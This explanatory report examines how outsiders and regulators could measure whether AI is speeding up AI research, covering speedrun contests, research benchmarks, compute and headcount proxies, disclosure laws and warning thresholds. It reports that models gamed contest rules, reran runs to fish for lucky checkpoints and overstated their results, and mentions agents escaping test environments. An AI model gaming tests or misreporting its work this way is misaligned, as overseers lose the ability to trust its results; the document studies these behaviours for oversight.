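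In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps, after about 10,000 runs between them. Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The better models ran more careful experiments. They repeated tests with borderline results, dropped changes that had stopped helping, and returned to failed ideas when the rest of the method changed. GPT-5.5 did far better when it could build on other people's work.

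A developer could distort such contests by training its models on them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does so with NanoGPT. The agents can distort the results too. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar race to train an image classifier, in which Fable introduced a new idea while older models mostly shortened the training schedule. But Fable also exploited gaps in the rules, so people had to check its work to tell how much of its improvement was real.

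### Testing whether a model can do research alone

Contests reward many small improvements to one program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find a new method by asking them to match a recent human paper they had never seen. The human paper introduced a reinforcement learning technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, and told them to beat a strong existing method.

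Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and in equal training time it achieved only 15%, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until luck improved their scores, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups overstated how useful and original the methods were, so a researcher would have had to check everything.

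Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training, but they still didn't match its result. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out a known idea, not just thinking of a new one. Because newer models are likely to have seen older papers, Epoch AI needs a new paper for every generation of models, and results from different papers are hard to compare.

Tests with many tasks are easier to repeat. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 models on 45 research tasks, allowing each attempt up to 12 hours on an H100 chip. A score of 0 means no improvement on a working baseline, and 100 means the best theoretically possible result. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and an agent raises this to 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 possible points and scores 71. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7, and GPT-6 Astra averaged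 24.9. No model averaged more than 6.2 on pretraining tasks.

These scores don't show how models compare with people, because a human researcher might also fall far short of 100. They also come from tests with small budgets, while frontier research often needs far larger experiments. OpenRSI is planning public tests that would use about 20,000 H100-hours per run. Smaller tests can be very cheap. In one task from Vals AI's *rsi index*, Fable 5.2 built a text compressor that came within 1% of a strong existing one, at a cost of $443.

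Such tests are leading indicators of full automation, because a model must be able to do research alone before a company can leave research to it. They measure ability but provide little evidence of how much developers use the models. A developer might not use a capable model because it costs too much or might leak secrets. A developer can also gain a lot from a model that fails these tests, if people choose the ideas and check the results. Epoch AI published its low scores in the same autumn that METR estimated Anthropic's pace had doubled. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived, but their tests can rule out only the kind in which agents work without people.

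### Hiring, computing and code

Outsiders can learn more about what a developer does from traces of its activity. The most basic is research headcount, which they can estimate from professional profiles and the author lists of papers. Anthropic's accounts imply roughly 5,300 employees, but that includes sales and other staff. No reliable public estimate separates out the researchers, so any figure for them needs a wide margin of error. Precision matters little, though, because if labour and experiment compute count equally, a 20% error in headcount changes the expected pace of finding multipliers by only about 10%.

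Job advertisements appear months before new staff become productive, and they can reveal what a secretive company is working on. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) discusses them as evidence about Chinese developers. But they are an ambiguous sign of how much AI is helping with research. A developer might advertise fewer research jobs because agents do the work or because it is short of money, and it might advertise more because agents make each researcher more valuable. One advertisement can also cover several jobs or none, and a company can easily hide or exaggerate its plans.

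Estimates of compute are better. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Epoch AI gives no error range with these headline figures and doesn't split them between research and serving customers. That split matters much more than an error in headcount. If research's share of Anthropic's compute is between 30% and 60%, the range considered earlier, the expected pace of finding multipliers is uncertain by a factor of 1.4.

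Public code gives more direct evidence of AI use. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping OpenAI's engineers, and the figure became public within days of the quarter's end. But Codex is a product, and research code might show a different trend. OpenAI could also change the figure at any time by moving work into or out of the public project.

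### Releases and prices

More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because they may only divide the same progress into smaller steps. Epoch AI lists many models from early 2023, such as Falcon-7B and LLaMA-13B, that scored far below the record. GPT-4 then held the top score for about a year while other companies kept releasing models. Counting only record-setting models would help, but a capabilities index already includes that information and also shows how large each step was.

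The falling price of a fixed level of capability is closer to a compute multiplier, since a better method lets a developer offer the same performance with less computing. Estimates of the decline are extremely uncertain, with Epoch AI's ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins or chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each unit of raw computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If computing cost the same per unit, that alone would cut the cost of running an unchanged model by over 40%.

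The cost of training a model to a fixed result is less exposed to business decisions because no company sets it, but estimates of its decline still depend on the method of counting. METR's review of NanoGPT cites one estimate that the cost has fallen about 75-fold since 2019, and another that training time on the same hardware has fallen 707-fold. Both estimates imply that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

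### Models that outsiders can't test

Companies may use their strongest models internally for months before anyone outside can use them. Every proxy based on public models then lags, and the same delay misses more progress as research speeds up. At Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 index points a year, a three-month delay misses 3.4 points of progress, and at twice that pace it misses 6.8.

If a developer permanently kept its best models for its own research, its public releases would improve more slowly even as its research sped up. Release dates and tests of public models would then make its research appear to be slowing down. Anthropic has already decided not to release one internal model.

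A developer can also release a model but limit what it does. METR quotes Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes new measures that make the model less effective at frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems. At first, users couldn't tell when these measures applied. Outsiders who tested Fable 5 on such work might have measured the restriction instead of the model's ability, although its strong result on the speedrun suggests it could still do some kinds of research.

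A developer that keeps its best models internal still needs chips, data centres, electricity and staff. Chips and staff are harder to hide than a model, so estimates of a developer's inputs remain useful, although they don't measure what it gets from those inputs. If spending kept growing while releases slowed, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the developer was hiding its progress or its research was failing.

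### Telling AI's contribution from extra spending

| Proxy | What it measures | How soon it moves | What else moves it | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | What people find with AI | Months later, once published | Money spent on searching | Pay for searches or keep results secret |
| NanoGPT records | Efficiency of small training runs | Within weeks | Number and skill of contestants | Train models on the contest |
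| Research tests | What a public model can do alone | Soon after release | Test budget, knowledge of the answer | Train on similar tasks or restrict the model |
| Public code | Coding activity | Within months | Choice of projects | Move work to private code |
| Headcount and job advertisements | Research labour | Before the research improves | Growth in other departments | Hide or exaggerate hiring |
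| Compute estimates | Supply of computing | Before or during research | Chip prices, customer demand | Hide the share used for research |
| Release frequency | How often products appear | After the research | Competition, marketing | Split or delay releases |
| Price of fixed capability | Cost of running models, plus profit | After the research | Better chips, competition | Sell below cost |

Outsiders can best track a speed-up by combining a capabilities index, which measures the pace of progress, with estimates of compute and headcount and with research tests repeated on the same budget. They can use the compute and headcount estimates to work out how much of a speed-up spending can explain. In the opening example, if growth in training compute rises from 3× to 4× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year instead of 9×, an acceleration factor of only 1.13. If experiment compute grows just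 as fast, the extra experiments raise the factor to about 1.2 after a year, so a much larger acceleration would need another cause.

Outsiders could use Anthropic's spending to estimate how fast its compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and Anthropic's accounts imply about $7.4 billion in 2025, so spending grew about 4.1× a year. Spending grew 4.8× from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. If the short-term rentals in that last quarter cost 50% more than ordinary contracts, the amount of computing grew about 4.0×. Steady growth keeps models improving but doesn't make them improve faster than before. An outsider could therefore have reached a rough version of METR's finding that extra training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. The steady growth also weakens the argument that extra experiment compute explains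 much of the acceleration, unless Anthropic shifted chips from customers to research.

Tests of how well AI agents do research help to show whether AI is a plausible cause of the part of a speedup that spending doesn't explain. When index scores began to rise faster in 2024, agents could do little research alone, so AI was an unlikely cause. By late 2026, agents could improve small training programs and handle much of the coding around an experiment, which makes AI a plausible cause. But people can still discover better ways to train models while agents are improving, and the public proxies would look the same whether people or agents caused the speedup.

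## What should AI developers disclose, and to whom?

A developer's own records could show whether people or agents caused a speed-up, which public evidence can't. Anthropic similarly argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so people need direct evidence from inside the companies. Each developer currently decides mostly for itself which of that evidence to publish.

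### What a company could measure

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed 14 measures of research automation. Some concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The six below relate most directly to speed and are shown with Chan and colleagues' ratings.

| Measure | How easy to collect | How sensitive | What else could change it |
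|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI use and uplift | Easy | Low | Novelty, rising expectations |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | New company priorities |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Moderate to easy | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to easy | High | Customer demand, more efficient software |
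| Capital share of research spending | Easy | Moderate | Chip prices, larger training runs |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Moderate to easy | Low to moderate | Better data, larger training runs |

Companies would have to collect most of these figures themselves. Outside groups could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, design the surveys, and write software that tracks researchers' time. The software could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, although staff may reasonably object. If researchers moved from writing code to directing agents and checking their work, Chan and colleagues would count that as strong evidence of automation.

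They recommend reading several measures together because a change in any one of them could have causes other than automation. Headcount, for example, is as ambiguous as job advertisements. But if the compute a company uses for its internal agents grows much faster than the compute it uses for customers, while its researchers spend less time coding and more time checking, automation is the most likely explanation.

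All the measures together could still miss an important change. If agents did everything except choose the research direction, that one human task could slow down the rest. Automating it would barely change the measures but could greatly speed up progress.

### A rising capital share

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI agents take over work from people, but it also depends on the price of chips. Amounts in this example are in millions of dollars.

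| | First year | Agents replace some staff | Chips cost 56% more | Agents replace some staff and chips cost 36% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 600 | 700 | 933 | 450 |
| Staff | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Other costs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital share | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Chip-hours, relative to the first year | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.17 |

The capital share rises by ten points whether the company automates research or pays more for its chips. In the fourth column, cheaper chips offset the effect of automation, so the share does not change. A regulator who saw only the capital share would mistake higher chip costs for automation in the third column and miss the automation in the fourth.

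Reporting chip-hours and staff numbers as well would solve this problem, because both stay constant when only the price changes. However, a rise in chip-hours could still come from a larger training run. To rule that out, the company would have to report how it divides its compute between training, experiments and internal agents.

### A standard list of research tasks

Companies can't compare surveys or time records if each defines "coding" or "research" differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a shared list of AI R&D tasks, modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague to help, because it lists tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computers.

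The new list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One task is to watch a training run and catch problems as they appear. Each task gets a score from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises.

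The current scores are Epoch AI's judgements. A developer could replace them with better evidence by asking staff about their uplift on each task, or by sorting its agents' logs into the same categories. It should also keep the weights fixed, for example at the share of time researchers spent on each task in 2024, so that the average doesn't rise just because people now do more of whatever AI does well.

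An average could still mislead, because a company that had automated 59 of 60 equally weighted tasks would score 98% even if the last task held up its research. Future AI systems might also do research in ways that don't resemble human work. They may not need to write memos for one another, for example, so we may learn little from whether memo-writing has been automated.

### What the rules require

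California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

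SB 53 is unusually relevant because a developer can't avoid its reporting duty by keeping a model unreleased. But the law doesn't require any measure of research speed. A company could double its pace of research, judge the catastrophic risk to be low and send a summary that doesn't mention the doubling. The law's protections for employees who report serious dangers mainly cover those whose job is to manage safety risks. An ordinary researcher who noticed that the pace had doubled, but saw no specific danger, might not be protected.

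New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws leave a gap, because faster research is not in itself a safety incident and so need not be reported as one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists self-improvement among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The duty to report begins when a model goes on sale in the EU, so reports may not cover the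 months when a developer uses the model only for research. In *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues warn that the Act may not apply at all to internal use outside the EU. They also conclude that SB 53 and the EU code reveal little about how far research automation has gone.

US federal arrangements are weaker still. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it covers research automation. Even if it does, access before release would come too late if a company had already used the model in its research for months.

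In September, six companies signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". Audits could uncover a speed-up in the companies' own research, but only if someone tells the auditors to measure it.

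### Who should see the figures?

When developers publish their figures, anyone can check the analysis. Outsiders found several problems in Anthropic's capability scores and OpenAI's loss curve within weeks of their release. But companies may publish only flattering figures, and publishing some useful figures would help their rivals.

Toner and colleagues suggest that developers give the public general figures and the government more detailed ones. The US government already has a channel for voluntary sharing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and could use existing legal powers such as the Defense Production Act to demand more. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal duties to disclose could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers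 more say over what staff share, and that the list of required disclosures could become outdated.

This is a reason to keep the list short and easy to change, but it doesn't justify relying on companies to share information voluntarily. They are most likely to stop when the information would lead to restrictions on them, which is when governments would need it most.

A government could also publish industry averages. These work well for thousands of farms or factories, but badly for a few frontier developers. Suppose three companies have acceleration factors of 2, 1 and 1. The published average of 1.33 doesn't show the public that one company has doubled its pace, but it may reveal this to rivals. Either of the other two companies can multiply the average by three, subtract its own figure and learn that the remaining two add up to 3. If it already suspects that one of them hasn't accelerated,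 it can infer that the other has doubled its pace.

Outside evaluators can study sensitive records and publish a conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report, and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The evaluators tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence. Readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

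Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. A legal right of access would be better than an invitation, because METR has to consider whether a company it criticizes will refuse it access next time.

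### The case for secrecy

On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company's research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee would have accepted an explanation of each redaction instead. Anthropic refused on 4 December, arguing in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers".

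Disclosure meant to warn people about faster research could also speed that research up. If a rival learned that Anthropic had doubled its pace of research by moving a quarter of its compute to internal agents, the rival could copy the decision without repeating the trials behind it.

The risk of helping rivals is much greater for some figures than for others. An acceleration factor shows rivals that a speed-up is possible but not how to achieve it, and METR has already published one for Anthropic. Total research headcount reveals little more, but a list of recent compute multipliers would reveal a great deal. OpenAI accepted some risk of helping its rivals when it published its loss curve.

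Secrecy also protects the company's profits, and outsiders can't easily separate that motive from concern about safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition between AI companies is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors while preparing to sell shares.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied on the day Anthropic refused. He accepted that there was a case for keeping sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a parliamentary committee. He asked Anthropic to share the full report confidentially by 11 December. This answers Anthropic's stated objection, unless it believes the committee would leak the report. Politicians may struggle to interpret the evidence, so the committee would also need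 technical advisers with access to it.

United States congressional committees could compel developers to disclose information, since they can issue subpoenas. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that 51 members wrote to the two companies in August and called for hearings, though their letters were about agents that had escaped test environments. Requesting METR's full report would be a natural next step for these members.

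SB 53 offers a useful compromise on redactions. A developer that removes information from a document the law requires must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. SB 53 doesn't require METR's report, and METR couldn't describe what Anthropic had removed from it. Applying the same rule to evaluators' reports would let readers know whether a missing page contained, say, a forecast or a training method.

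Publishing figures after a delay can also protect secrets, but it makes the figures less useful as a warning. Rivals learn less from how a company divided its compute a year ago than from how it divides it now. If research is moving at twice its old pace, a one-year delay hides what would once have been two years of progress. A government should therefore receive such figures immediately, even if the public gets them later.

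### What happens when a measure has consequences

A figure that companies publish only for information may become less reliable once it can be used to restrict them, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. This could happen with pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers agree not to cross certain thresholds, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

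Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees with the aim but sees weaknesses in using loss as a limit, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make its loss look worse without making its model less capable.

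The third weakness is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would fit badly as companies turned to other methods.

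Larsen, Lifland and Westover think auditors could catch most obvious cheating by reading a company's training code and data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company might have good technical reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once, which could change its loss on the standard test.

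The limit also lets unused research accumulate. If researchers find multipliers worth 3× a year during a one-year limit, the next training run after it ends can use the whole threefold gain at once, or a ninefold gain if AI has doubled the researchers' pace. The loss curve would look flat all year. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it would gain some time and could be improved later, but they would much prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

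Companies could distort other measures by relabeling their work. If a rule limited the compute a company spends on improving its models, the company might describe experiments as product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignoring work that uses very little compute. Some safety research would then count against the limit, but a company would gain less by changing labels.

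Developers sometimes want to play down a research speed-up, but a speed-up also appeals to investors and recruits. An evaluator should therefore compare what a company tells each audience. Misleading investors is illegal, so a claim in a share-offering document may be a useful check on a risk report.

### Designing a warning

A good warning system would use measures that change at different times. Uplift and the compute used by internal agents change first, followed by how quickly developers find compute multipliers, then pretraining loss, and finally capability scores. Early measures leave more time to respond but are weaker evidence of faster progress, so they should trigger less burdensome responses.

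For example, a first level could apply when measured uplift reaches 4. Under the assumptions of the opening example, an uplift of 4 gives an acceleration factor of 1.5, and an uplift of 9 gives a factor of 2. The company would then have to report more often and give evaluators more access. A second level could apply when the rate of progress has doubled, and require stronger safeguards or a slower pace. It would apply even if measured uplift stayed low, because faster progress leaves less time to respond, whatever its cause.

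Everyone should agree on the baseline before seeing the new data, because small choices can change the result. Moving the break in the trend by one model more than doubled one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. The agreement should name the baseline period, the test, the rule for dating models and the statistical method. It should also say how to replace benchmarks that become too easy. The simplest way is to run the old and new benchmarks on the same models for a while and publish both sets of results.

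Developers should report at set intervals, because a company that reports only when it releases a model can delay a report by not releasing one. Anthropic already publishes periodic risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change its policy at any time. Mowshowitz also says that the one-month gap between the events in the August 2026 report and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

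If developers report quarterly and take a month to prepare each report, the latest published figures are between one and four months old. With monthly reports prepared in a week, the figures would never be more than about five weeks old. Monthly reporting seems practical for figures that developers can collect automatically, such as chip-hours and test scores, while surveys and task experiments could remain quarterly.

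Developers should also file a report when staff begin to use a new model widely. Anthropic has said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that improves future models, which creates a natural opportunity for such a report. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is far too short. He assumes six more generations, so the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Two weeks is also too short to measure uplift properly, though it is enough to run a fixed set of research tests. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a small experiment, if a few staff could use the model on tasks whose results the company didn't keep.

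The company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has reached a level. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would decide, and Larsen and colleagues would support it only if a reasonable third party did. It would be sensible for the company to supply the data, an evaluator to apply the agreed method and publish the result, and a government body to decide on the response. The company could object to publishing the details, but not to publishing the result.

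False alarms are costly. They delay useful products, may hand the lead to a less careful company and teach people to ignore the next alarm. A missed alarm means that models improve faster than safeguards. If p is the probability that progress has really doubled, F the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the harm that a response would prevent if the alarm were real, then responding is worthwhile when:

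p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a real doubling does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a 10% probability of a doubling is enough to justify a response. The roughly 40% chance that Anthropic's pace had more than doubled, calculated earlier from METR's interval, would justify any response that does less than two thirds as much harm in a false alarm as it might prevent in a real doubling. Extra reporting easily meets that condition. It is much harder to say whether a long pause does, because people disagree about how much harm it would do and how much it might prevent.

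Checking more often raises the risk of a false alarm, so an alarm based on monthly reports should require either stronger evidence than one based on quarterly reports or confirmation the following month.

### A minimal set of disclosures

Six items would cover most of what outsiders now lack.

| Item | Who receives it, and when | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and dates for every model in wide internal use, on a fixed scale | Public, quarterly; evaluators, monthly | An acceleration factor that includes unreleased models |
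| Training compute and loss on a fixed text for each large pretraining run | Evaluators, after each run; the public sees the trend | The pace of finding compute multipliers in pretraining |
| Chip-hours for experiments, training, internal agents and customers | Government and evaluators, monthly; public, a year later | How much of a speed-up extra compute explains |
| Number of researchers, and how a sample of them spend their time | Public headcount, quarterly; evaluators see the rest | How much human labour went into research, and how much went into rebuilding code or checking agents |
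| Uplift on a fixed sample of tasks, and a survey about the value of AI's help | Public, quarterly, with the exact questions | A warning before better models appear |
| A dated log of the main research improvements | Evaluators only, continuously | Whether the gains are new, and whether people or agents found them |

A developer should already have most of the data for the first four items. Chan and colleagues expect companies to track compute carefully for their own planning and to keep staff numbers in their personnel records. The uplift study would take more effort, because staff would have to spend time on tasks chosen for measurement instead of research.

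The log of improvements would add the most, but companies also have the best reason to protect it. Each entry would record when someone first showed that the idea worked on a small model, whether a person or an agent proposed it, and how long it waited for compute to run experiments. An evaluator could publish the counts without describing any method. For example, if 25 of the 40 improvements in a new model dated from before 2026, much of the model's gain would come from a backlog of earlier research. If agents had proposed 12 of the other 15, and those 12 supplied most of the remaining gain, that would be far stronger evidence that AI was speeding up research than any public evidence.
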